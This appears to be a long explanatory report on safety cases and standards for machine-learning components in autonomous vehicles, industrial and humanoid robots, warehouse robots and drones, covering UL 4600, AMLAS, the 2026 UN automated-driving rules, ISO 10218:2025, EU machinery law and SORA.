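UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies this approach to autonomous vehicles. Developers state and defend their own claims, and the standard doesn't prescribe sensors, algorithms or a number of test miles. It does provide long lists of topics that the case must address, including training data, maintenance, misuse and the behaviour of people around the vehicle, because people who write an argument are bad at noticing what they have left out. A developer may argue that a topic doesn't apply but must write down why.

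UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. For the taxi, one indicator could be the share of stop signs detected too late for gentle braking. If the fleet exceeds the threshold, the claim is wrong, even if no taxi has crashed.

UL 4600 lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A thorough, well-argued safety case can therefore meet the standard even if many people would consider the vehicle too dangerous.

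ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, focuses more on the engineering that produces the evidence, with guidance on designing, verifying and validating vehicles at SAE Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system must operate within its operational design domain without relying on a person to take over. A team could use ISO/TS 5083 to plan its work and UL 4600 to look for gaps in the safety argument it builds from the results.

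### One stop-sign detector, from hazard to test result

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) gives much more detail than either document on how to argue that a single trained network is safe. Each of its six stages contributes part of the safety argument, and the team returns to earlier stages when it finds problems in later ones.

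*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, applies a closely related process to a network that finds road signs in camera images. Hawkins also helped develop AMLAS, and the table arranges his example by AMLAS stage. The example stops before deployment.

| AMLAS stage | What the team does | Result for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
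| 1. Scoping | Derives what the vehicle needs from the model | Detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, a limit on false detections, position correct to 1.2 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Restates this in terms measurable on the model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 across listed conditions |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | About 52,000 images in 43 sign classes |
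| 4. Learning | Trains and selects a model | One network chosen from many candidates |
| 5. Verification | Has other people test it on separate data | Score of 0.90 holds up to a haze level of 0.5 |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model in the vehicle and monitors it | Not covered |

The system hazard is that the car drives through a stop sign. A vehicle-level analysis sets how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, and the system architect uses the frame rate and braking distance to calculate how well the detector must perform on individual camera frames. False detections matter too, because a car that brakes for a nonexistent stop sign can be hit from behind.

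The change from signs to frames can hide signs that the detector misses completely. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera taking 30 frames a second would capture the sign about 170 times. Missing nine of those frames at random would do no harm, but a sticker or an overhanging branch spoils every frame of the same sign. A detector that recognises 19 signs out of 20 in every frame, and the twentieth in none, also scores 95% overall. If the car passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it would miss five completely. The team could prevent this by applying the 95% to each sign separately, or by counting missed signs as well as missed frames.

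In the second stage, Hawkins combines the three vehicle-level requirements into one score, mean average precision, which reflects how many signs the model finds, how many of its reports are correct, and how well its boxes overlap the real signs. A single score is convenient for training, but it lets a model make up for missed signs with fewer false alarms, and at a junction a missed sign is usually worse. The overlap is also measured in the image, whereas the safety requirement is in metres on the road. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three original requirements, but the example contains no figures to support one.

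The score has to hold across 1,728 combinations of conditions: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

The data requirements follow from this list and include equal numbers of images of every British sign and examples of each viable combination of conditions. The images in the example come from German roads, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. It also merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs. To make up for shortages, it adds artificial fog, rain and glare, some of it produced by generative AI, and checks random samples of the results.

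This data is thin. Dividing 52,000 images equally among 43 classes gives about 1,200 images per sign, fewer than the 1,728 combinations, even before the team sets aside a fifth for internal testing. Many combinations won't occur in practice, but a large share of the others would have one image or none. The data also lacks signs that exist only in Britain, and deleting German signs doesn't add them. Both points are defeaters. More synthetic images could resolve the first, provided the network responds to artificial rain as it does to real rain, a claim that also needs evidence.

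The team trains the detector starting from a network that an autonomous truck used earlier, and logs the reason for each design choice. It then picks the candidate that best balances missed signs against false detections.

People who had no part in development assemble the verification data. They add extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. A tool called DeepCert then measures how much disturbance the model tolerates, and the selected model meets its required score up to a haze level of 0.5. This supports a claim about haze up to that level, but the requirement covers "high" fog, so someone still has to establish how the artificial scale relates to visibility on a road. Hawkins also wants the detector to do at least as well in fog as a competent driver, which the haze measurement alone can't show because it doesn't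 compare the model with a person.

One remedy he suggests is to let the vehicle drive only up to a certain level of fog. The vehicle then has to recognise when the fog has reached that level, which shifts part of the burden to another component.

The sixth AMLAS stage would deal with such dependencies. The team would install the detector, drive the car past real signs and check whether it meets the original vehicle-level requirements, rather than checking the score. The team would also monitor whether the assumptions behind the earlier stages still hold. Hawkins's design already has a step that rejects images that are too dark or noisy and can trigger a safe state. A fog limit would need a similar check.

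### What Waymo and Aurora publish

A whole vehicle has many such components, and its safety case has to connect them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in the vehicle's architecture (a failing sensor, for example), its driving behaviour (cutting in on a cyclist) and the operation of the service (a passenger stepping out into traffic). It sets acceptance criteria for these hazards and separately reviews whether the argument and its evidence are credible. A 2025 follow-up, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, explains how the company decides whether to approve a new software release.

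The truck developer Aurora published the upper part of its argument as a tree of claims in its *Safety Case Framework* (2021). The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that the vehicles drive proficiently in normal conditions, that they respond safely to faults, that the company corrects safety problems as it finds them, that the vehicles withstand foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Aurora said in spring 2025 that it had completed the safety case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston.

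Waymo has therefore described how it reaches a decision, and Aurora has described what it thinks it has to prove. Both companies withhold most of the evidence and the numerical thresholds. An outsider can see that Aurora claims its trucks respond safely to faults but can't check which faults it tested or how often a truck responded badly. Waymo does publish crash data, which a later section examines.

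The main argument for secrecy is commercial. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, told the American regulator that a safety case reveals design choices, validation methods and the reasons behind critical engineering decisions. That is a fair reason to withhold details of the software, but a weaker one for withholding acceptance thresholds, which mostly reveal how much risk the company will accept.

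### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two closely related texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum also amended about ninety older regulations to work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. The new rules start at SAE Level 3 and leave driver-assistance systems to other regulations, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles among the categories that Regulation No. 185 covers.

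Much of the public detail comes from the January 2026 draft of the GTR, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation criticised clause by clause. The forum made further changes before the vote, so provisions may differ in the final text.

A **safety management system** is the set of company-wide processes for managing risk. Auditors examine these processes, which must extend to the manufacturer's suppliers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that a process depends on the people running it and guarantees no minimum level of safety. This is true of the management system alone, but the rules pair it with a safety case for the vehicle.

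The draft asks for a safety case containing a description of the system, a safety concept, and an argument linking its claims to evidence. An independent reviewer has to review the case. The manufacturer must support it with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

**Credibility of simulation.** A simulator can repeat a rare event thousands of times, but the results are of little use if the simulated camera can see through fog that would block the real camera's view. The draft therefore requires evidence that the simulation tools are credible, including the qualifications of the people who use them. The Alliance wants assessors to look at the simulator's outputs instead. It has a point, because a qualified engineer can still build a bad model, while comparing simulated braking with braking on a track tests the simulator directly.

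**In-service reporting.** Manufacturers must report some events promptly and others in periodic reports. Under the draft, an event can be reportable if someone needed medical attention or a vehicle had to be towed. The Alliance says this could include a person buying a bandage at a pharmacy, or a car left undrivable by a minor knock to a sensor. Reporting such events would add work, but a series of small knocks may reveal a perception problem before it causes a serious injury.

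A self-driving system must at least match a "competent and careful human driver", but the Alliance complains that nobody has defined this benchmark in measurable terms. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers use approaches based on a reference driver, approaches based on behaviour, or both, with no presumption that either is better. Manufacturers must explain their choice and select any data on human drivers appropriately.

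Comparing a self-driving system with human drivers can give considerably different results depending on which drivers are used. Crash figures for all drivers include crashes involving people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a system that matches the average may still be less safe than a careful driver. A model of how an attentive driver would react in a given scenario sets a stricter standard, but only for the scenarios somebody thought to include.

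The draft also states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". The Alliance calls this unachievable and would prefer to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. The word "cause" makes the rule less strict, since a car that another driver hits from behind may not have caused the collision. But the draft acknowledges that causation is complicated, and assessors in different countries could reach different conclusions about the same crash.

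### What the UN rules say about AI

The rules are technology-neutral, so a car that relies on one large end-to-end network has to meet the same requirements as a car with a conventional planner. Regulators have not yet settled whether such networks need their own rules. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group first identify the problems with end-to-end systems, then discuss possible specific requirements, and only then draft amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include the difficulty of seeing how the model makes decisions, reproducing its results, and finding the root cause of an accident.

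Each of these weakens a particular part of a safety case. For example, if investigators can't establish why a car failed to stop, the manufacturer will struggle to show that a retrained model has removed the cause.

The Netherlands proposed an AI management system, which would regulate how a company handles data, model development, changes and monitoring. It would not require AI tests for individual products or new approvals for model updates. Manufacturers could then correct faults quickly, but regulators would have to trust the company's own process to catch an update that makes the car worse. The successor working group has until January 2029 to submit draft amendments.

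### Two routes into law

The two texts belong to different treaties, which determine who checks the safety case and when.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Main route | Type approval: an authority approves the vehicle before sale | Each country adapts the rules to its own system, including self-certification |
| Status in December 2026 | Adopted by the forum, not yet in force | Established, but binding only through national law |

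UN News expected the new framework to enter into force about a month after the June vote, but the treaty procedure for Regulation No. 185 takes longer. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries in the 1958 Agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, about 30 January 2027 at the earliest.

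GTR No. 26 has no comparable date by which vehicles everywhere must comply. The American vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that the forum establishes a GTR by vote. Each country in the 1998 Agreement is then expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, and a country that decides it can't must give its reasons in writing. China has already drafted a more detailed national regulation based on the GTR, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

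Authorities will have to apply some unfinished rules. In autumn 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A guidance document is meant to help countries interpret the regulation consistently, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date, which may be after the regulation enters into force.

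### US and UK law

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before sale. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the agency lacks both the legal authority and the technical staff to approve safety cases. By law, the federal standards must be objective and concern the vehicle's performance, so a requirement to write a good safety argument doesn't fit well among them. The Alliance suggests a separate regulation on documentation, with audits instead of advance approval.

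American companies have no general federal duty to submit a safety case before deploying a driverless vehicle. States have their own testing permits, with different conditions. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments on new federal guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The guidance is voluntary, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. NHTSA is also looking for rules to remove. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the agency's request for comments on standards that may no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose.

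Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises self-driving vehicles in advance, and a named company remains responsible for how each one drives. The safety principles under the Act must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, which is close to the UN benchmark. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety-relevant information or give false information. In 2025, the government said it planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with a permit scheme for passenger services before then.

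The European Union already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk and to run a safety management system. The UN regulation extends a procedure that European authorities already know, while the United States would have to create a new one.

### Can developers judge their own case?

Critics usually object that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because a team that sets out to argue that its vehicle is safe tends to look for evidence that agrees. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing the case had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe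 anyway, and treated the work largely as paperwork.

Nimrod also had outside advisers, so involving a second organisation doesn't guarantee a sound safety case. An independent assessor helps only if they know enough to find the gaps, can see the unfavourable results, and are free to refuse approval. According to the Alliance, the January draft of the GTR doesn't specify whether reviewers must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need. The Alliance would like internal reviewers to be allowed if they are organisationally separate. Internal reviewers see more of the evidence, but they may feel pressure to approve the case because their employer loses money when a launch is delayed.

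The Alliance also claims that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases at the depth the draft calls for. It is an interested party and uses the claim to argue against review before deployment. But if the claim is roughly right, type approval may in practice only check that the documents are complete, which a biased case can pass.

Explicit defeaters address the bias more directly, because they require engineers to look for reasons the argument might fail. For the stop-sign detector, someone would have to ask whether the network always misses certain signs despite the 95% figure, and the team could not close the question without an answer. The method still depends on a company wanting to hear the doubts. American law gives companies a reason not to write them down, since a plaintiff's lawyer may obtain the safety case after a crash. The Alliance asks that internal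 safety analyses not be used as admissions in court. This protection could make engineers more candid, but it could also keep injured people from learning that the company knew about a danger, so disclosure to the regulator would have to remain mandatory.

Because the developer doesn't choose what happens on the road, safety performance indicators can show that a claim is wrong even if everyone in the company believed it. It is hard, though, to find measurements that give a warning before people get hurt. The European Commission presented a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to the UN working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The study measured how well simple indicators separate crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832.

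These are good scores, but both quantities shrink almost by definition just before a collision, so the scores are weaker evidence of how early the indicator would warn. The data also come from human drivers. A driverless car may keep a perfect following distance and still drive through a stop sign because its model failed to detect the sign. A useful indicator for that failure would compare the signs on a map with those the car detected. Developers choose most of these indicators and their thresholds, so an assessor should ask which claims in the case have no indicator that could prove them wrong.

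## What differs for industrial robots, humanoids and drones?

A driverless car has to recognise pedestrians because it shares the road with them. Factories can usually keep people away from robots, so engineers built industrial robot safety around measures that don't depend on the robot recognising anything. Most of these measures still protect people when a learned model chooses the robot's movements, but they work less well once a robot leaves its cell or has to balance. Drones need different measures.

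### Fences, stops and limits

The simplest measure is a fence with a switch on the gate. Opening the gate triggers a protective stop, and the robot stays still until someone outside the cell resets it. Where workers reach in often, a light curtain or laser scanner can replace the gate. These devices work the same way whatever controls the arm. If a neural network misreads an image, the arm can swing anywhere inside the fence without hurting anyone, as long as the fence is strong enough and far enough from the robot.

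A technician teaching the robot a new path may have to stand inside the fence. The robot then moves at no more than 250 mm a second, slowly enough for most people to step back, and the technician holds a switch that stops the robot if they let go or clench their hand.

Engineers build these functions to a performance level (PL), the machinery version of an integrity level, from PL a up to PL e. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the committees behind those standards, gives PL d as the default for protective stops and the speed limit, but only PL c for the emergency stop. The emergency stop probably gets the lower grade because it is a backup that depends on someone pressing a button, while a protective stop has to work without human action. PL d corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, 10 to 100 times the hardware target for ASIL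 D in cars.

### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool, the workpiece and the cell. The division matters because an arm that is fairly harmless with a foam gripper can be dangerous with a blade.

In February 2025, new editions of both parts replaced the 2011 editions. The old edition set one general performance level for safety functions, whereas the new one lists functions separately. Designers can depart from a default level if they do a more thorough risk assessment. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few. Very weak robots form a new Class I, which has lighter requirements for their controls.

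The largest addition to Part 2 comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Part 2 now provides for three kinds of collaboration:

- In hand-guided control, a worker steers the arm directly.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. A later section works out the distances.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only gently enough to stay within set limits.

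*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formulas for separation distance became binding and that the force and pressure limits for 29 body regions kept their values in an informative annex. The main text still refers to those limits and requires integrators, the companies that install robots, to measure contact forces and pressures. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to Part 1 that collaboration depends on the application, so nobody can validate a robot on its own as collaborative.

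Machine learning does not appear in ISO's list of the main changes to Part 1, or in the title of any clause. This matters little for many robots, because a speed limit or a protective stop works regardless of where the motion command came from. If a vision-language-action model (VLA) commands a speed of two metres a second, a limit of 250 mm a second still holds the arm to that limit.

The first of two remaining difficulties is that Part 2 relies on the integrator knowing the robot's tasks in advance. Suppose an integrator has assessed a robot for moving cardboard boxes, and a worker tells its VLA to fetch a screwdriver. The arm pushes no harder, but the screwdriver's tip concentrates the force on a few square millimetres of skin, so the measured pressures no longer apply. The integrator can restrict the accepted instructions or keep sharp objects out of reach, but either measure reduces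 the range of tasks a general-purpose robot can do.

The second arises when the model itself performs the safety function, for example by distinguishing a worker from a pallet so that the robot stops only for workers. The model then has to meet the performance level of a protective stop, but it has the same gaps in specification and evidence as a pedestrian detector in a car. Companies still have a commercial reason to try this. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers consider safety a condition for industrial use but also report that overly cautious stops reduce efficiency.

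### One contact limit, worked through

Power and force limiting turns a limit on force into a limit on speed. The calculation treats the body part as a spring. When the robot hits it, the energy of the impact compresses the spring, and the force peaks when all that energy is stored:

½μv² = F² / 2k, so v = F / √(μk)

Here v is the highest permissible speed of the robot relative to the person, F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. The reduced mass μ combines the effective masses of the robot (m_R) and the body part (m_H): 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. μ is always smaller than either mass, because a body part that is free to move absorbs less of the impact.

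ISO/TS 15066 gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The limit is higher for a brief blow. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives 280 N for the first half second on the back of the hand and 140 N after that.

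The specification lets engineers estimate the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. For an illustrative arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg payload, m_R is 12 kg. The reduced mass is then 0.571 kg, and

v = 280 / √(0.571 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 m/s.

The next table repeats the calculation for other contacts with the same arm. A clamped hand cannot recoil, so μ equals the robot's full 12 kg and the lower force limit applies. The limit for the face is no higher for brief impacts.

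| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness | Reduced mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, clamped against a table | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 12 kg | 0.15 m/s |
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 9.2 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Face, free to recoil | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 3.2 kg | 0.13 m/s |

The speed limit for a robot arm that might hit a person's hand is nine times lower if the arm could trap the hand against a table. An integrator who programs a fixed path can check where trapping is possible and slow the arm only there. A learned controller may approach the table from any direction, so unless something else restricts its path, the integrator has to assume that the arm could trap a hand near any hard surface. In the *StairVLA* experiments, the limit on how far the arm can move in each step would allow 1 metre a second at 20 Hz.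 If that arm had the mass assumed here, this speed would be acceptable for a free hand but almost seven times the limit for a trapped one.

Researchers have tried to recover some of the lost speed. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) finds that the half-mass rule generally gives lower speed limits than a calculation based on the mass a person would actually feel, which depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use the motors to make the arm behave as if it were lighter, so it can move faster within the same safety limits. However, a software fault would restore the arm's real mass, a risk the cruder half-mass rule avoids because it doesn't depend on the controller.

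Robots can also gain speed by applying contact limits only when a person is close. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes this approach, which makes safety depend on knowing where the person is.

### Robots that fall over when switched off

All these measures rely on a robot being harmless without power. That is roughly true of an arm bolted to the floor, whose brakes lock when the current stops, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright and can fall if they lose power.

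The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under power before cutting it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study, avoids category 0 stops for its humanoid because the robot would fall if it lost power immediately.

Such a fall would far exceed the contact limits. If the centre of mass of a 70 kg robot drops by 0.7 metres, it releases about 480 joules, whereas the chest limit in the table corresponds to about 1.6 joules. Only part of the energy would go into a person underneath, but even a small part would exceed the limit.

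The study therefore brings the humanoid to a controlled standstill, which it cautiously likens to a category 1 stop. Conventional safety components outside the robot can deliver the stop signal reliably, and a watchdog stops the robot if communication fails. The remaining gap is inside the robot, where the controller that receives the signal hands over to the balancing software. In Figure's Helix 02, a trained network does the balancing, so stopping such a robot would probably depend on a learned model when people most need the stop to work.

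Even a good stopping routine may fail if the robot starts from a bad position. A humanoid standing with both feet on the floor can lower itself safely, but one in mid-stride with a heavy box may already be unable to recover. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the "safe-stoppable envelope" as the set of states from which a given fallback controller can reliably reach a stable posture, and trains a neural network to predict whether the robot is inside it. The robot should always stay inside the envelope, because someone could press the stop button at any moment. This requirement is useful, but the monitor is a learned model whose errors need bounding.

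Manufacturers currently rely on barriers as well. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says the company gave its humanoid Digit a category 1 stop but considered this insufficient to protect people nearby, so every deployed Digit works behind physical barriers when its motion or stability poses a risk. The company hopes its next model can share a space with people at a safe distance.

No published standard fully covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. BSI explains that ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial use. A planned standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover these robots. According to ISO, it applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a humanoid in a home or a shop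 would be outside it. A second part would deal with integrating the robots into applications.

In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft out for consultation. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

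Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the working group, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and let makers choose the method. One robot might put down its load and get onto all fours before switching off, while another might crouch. Testers will still have to decide how many starting positions a robot must be able to reach its safe posture from, and how often it may fail.

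### From a warehouse hazard to a monitoring requirement

Warehouse robots can usually stand still safely, but they share aisles with people all day, which places more demands on their perception. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a presentation by the head of Amazon Robotics' safety centre, analyses one such robot using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The robot carries shelves at up to 2 metres a second and uses a neural network to combine lidar and camera data.

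In STPA, analysts first identify the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the machine as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and ask how each command could be dangerous. For example, a stop command can be missing, come too late or last too long. Finally, they look for causes, including ones where nothing has broken.

One of Negri's chains runs as follows:

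1. The loss is an injured worker, and the hazard is a robot in contact with a worker or very close to one.
2. The unsafe action is that the perception software reports a wrong picture of the surroundings with high confidence.
3. A possible cause is a change in the warehouse lighting. In Negri's scenario, detection accuracy drops from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, and the robot has no means of noticing.
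4. The resulting requirements are that the robot slow to 0.5 metres a second within two seconds of detecting unfamiliar inputs, drift or a degraded sensor, and that operators see live safety figures and investigate within 24 hours if any worsens by more than 5%.

A second chain starts with fleet size. The designers planned for 20 robots, but the warehouse runs 50, which raises the software's response time from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot at full speed then travels 36 cm before the software responds, instead of 4 cm. Each robot works as designed, so a search for broken parts would not find the problem. The corresponding requirement is to issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and within 150 milliseconds in all cases, after detecting a person within braking distance.

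Negri assigns most of the monitoring to a supervisor that sits above the robot's navigation software. The supervisor tracks sensor health, response times and drift, and it can slow the robot gradually. The original design could only let the robot continue or make an emergency stop.

The method shows clearly where monitoring is necessary, but several of the numbers need more work. If accuracy declines steadily in the lighting scenario, the 5% alarm goes off only after more than two months. A robot at full speed can cover almost 4 metres in the two seconds it has to slow down, so it could meet that requirement and still break another of Negri's constraints, which caps its speed at 1 metre a second within 2 metres of a person. The 100-millisecond limit counts from detection, so slow perception might not violate it. Detecting 98% of hazards over 50,000 test scenarios allows 1,000 misses.

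According to the presentation, the new design satisfies all eight of its safety requirements. In March 2026 this claim applied only to the design, because Amazon had not yet scheduled the 30-day pilot with 10 robots or the six-month trial with 120.

### The EU Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

In the European Union, a warehouse robot's person detector may soon need approval from an outside body. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Makers can assess most machinery themselves, but the Regulation always requires third-party assessment for a few categories. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the assessment covers only the learned system.

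The maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. The notified body can examine the machine type, check an individual machine, or approve and supervise the maker's full quality system. This requirement applies even if the maker follows a harmonised standard.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A narrow reading covers only models that keep learning after delivery, so a model frozen after training would not need mandatory assessment. A broad reading covers any safety function whose behaviour came from training. The wording favours the narrow reading, since a frozen model does not evolve, but a frozen person detector is just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning, so the broad reading fits the purpose better. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a maker who relies on the narrow reading takes a legal risk.

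On either reading, whether a model falls into these categories depends on its function. A VLA that only plans an arm's path stays out of them if a conventional scanner and a rated stop protect people. Makers therefore have a strong reason, besides the engineering arguments, to keep learned models out of safety functions.

The Regulation also requires the control systems of self-evolving machines to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions, and let people correct the machine at any time. Software limits can easily define a movement space, but a task is harder to define for a robot designed to accept new instructions.

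ISO 10218 helps with the rest of the robot. According to IBF Solutions, the European Commission listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so makers who follow them are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover. But this listing is under the old directive, which ends little more than four months after that date. For makers to keep the presumption, the standards must also be listed under the new Regulation.

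The AI Act originally also classified an AI safety component as high-risk if the machine containing it needed third-party assessment, which added duties on training data, documentation and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the high-risk duties, until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

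Under the Omnibus agreement that Parliament and Council announced in May 2026, the AI Act would no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission could add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. Makers would then deal with one law instead of two. How much protection would be lost depends on the delegated acts, because the Machinery Regulation itself covers training data in much less detail than the AI Act.

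### Drones: grading the flight before the software

A drone cannot stop in mid-air without power, and it cannot be kept behind a fence. European rules deal with this largely by controlling where drones fly. Small drones on low-risk flights need no authorisation, while the riskiest operations need certification much like a crewed aircraft's. For the category in between, operators usually apply the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. Version 2.5 of SORA dates from 2024.

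SORA first grades the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size, its speed and the population density below. It then grades the chance of meeting other aircraft, from ARC-a (very low) to ARC-d. Together, the two grades determine the SAIL, a level from I to VI that sets how much evidence the operator must provide about the drone, the crew and the procedures.

For example, a drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres a second has a ground risk class of 4 over farmland with 40 people per square kilometre. A tested parachute that lowers the harm of a crash can reduce this to 3. With ARC-b, which is typical of low flight over the countryside, the result is SAIL II. Over a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre, the ground risk class starts at 6 and the parachute reduces it to 5. With ARC-c, the result is SAIL IV, so the operator needs considerably stronger evidence for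 the same drone and software.

SORA also requires containment, meaning that the drone must not stray from its planned area into a more populated one next to it. An independent system that ends the flight at the boundary works like a factory fence, because it doesn't need to evaluate the learned model's decisions. Unlike a fenced area in a factory, though, the area inside the boundary may still have people under the flight path, and SORA has no separate grade for a learned model operating there.

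The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on such criteria. It sorts AI applications by authority: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts alongside a person who keeps oversight, and Level 3 acts largely alone. Its 2024 concept paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI based on this work and consulted on them until February 2026. The proposal also stops at Level 2, so it covers a drone that warns its remote pilot about obstacles but not one that chooses its own route unsupervised.

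The matching industry standard, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, describes how to develop and certify aviation products containing machine learning. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. Its first edition focuses on supervised learning completed before the product enters service.

Aviation's preference for frozen models follows from how authorities certify aircraft. An approval covers one exact configuration, and any change needs a separate assessment. A model that learned in flight would change the configuration without anyone deciding to, and two drones of the same type would gradually start to behave differently. Tests on one would then be poor evidence of how the other behaves, and after a crash, investigators might be unable to reproduce the model as it was a week earlier. In its 2024 roadmap, the American aviation regulator similarly distinguished "learned" AI, which stays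 fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

A frozen model can still perform worse as its surroundings change, as in Negri's lighting scenario. The operator then needs a retrained version and a new assessment, which takes time. Authorities accept this delay because freezing the model at least lets them establish which version was flying.

### The sectors compared

The table compares the position in Europe in December 2026. Both robot columns concern workplaces without public access.

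| | Road vehicles | Industrial robots | Balancing robots | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety framework | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | ISO 10218:2025 | ISO 25785-1, in development | SORA, for medium-risk flights |
| Main protection for people | The vehicle's own perception and driving | Separation, rated stops, limits on speed and force | Physical barriers | Limits on where the drone flies |
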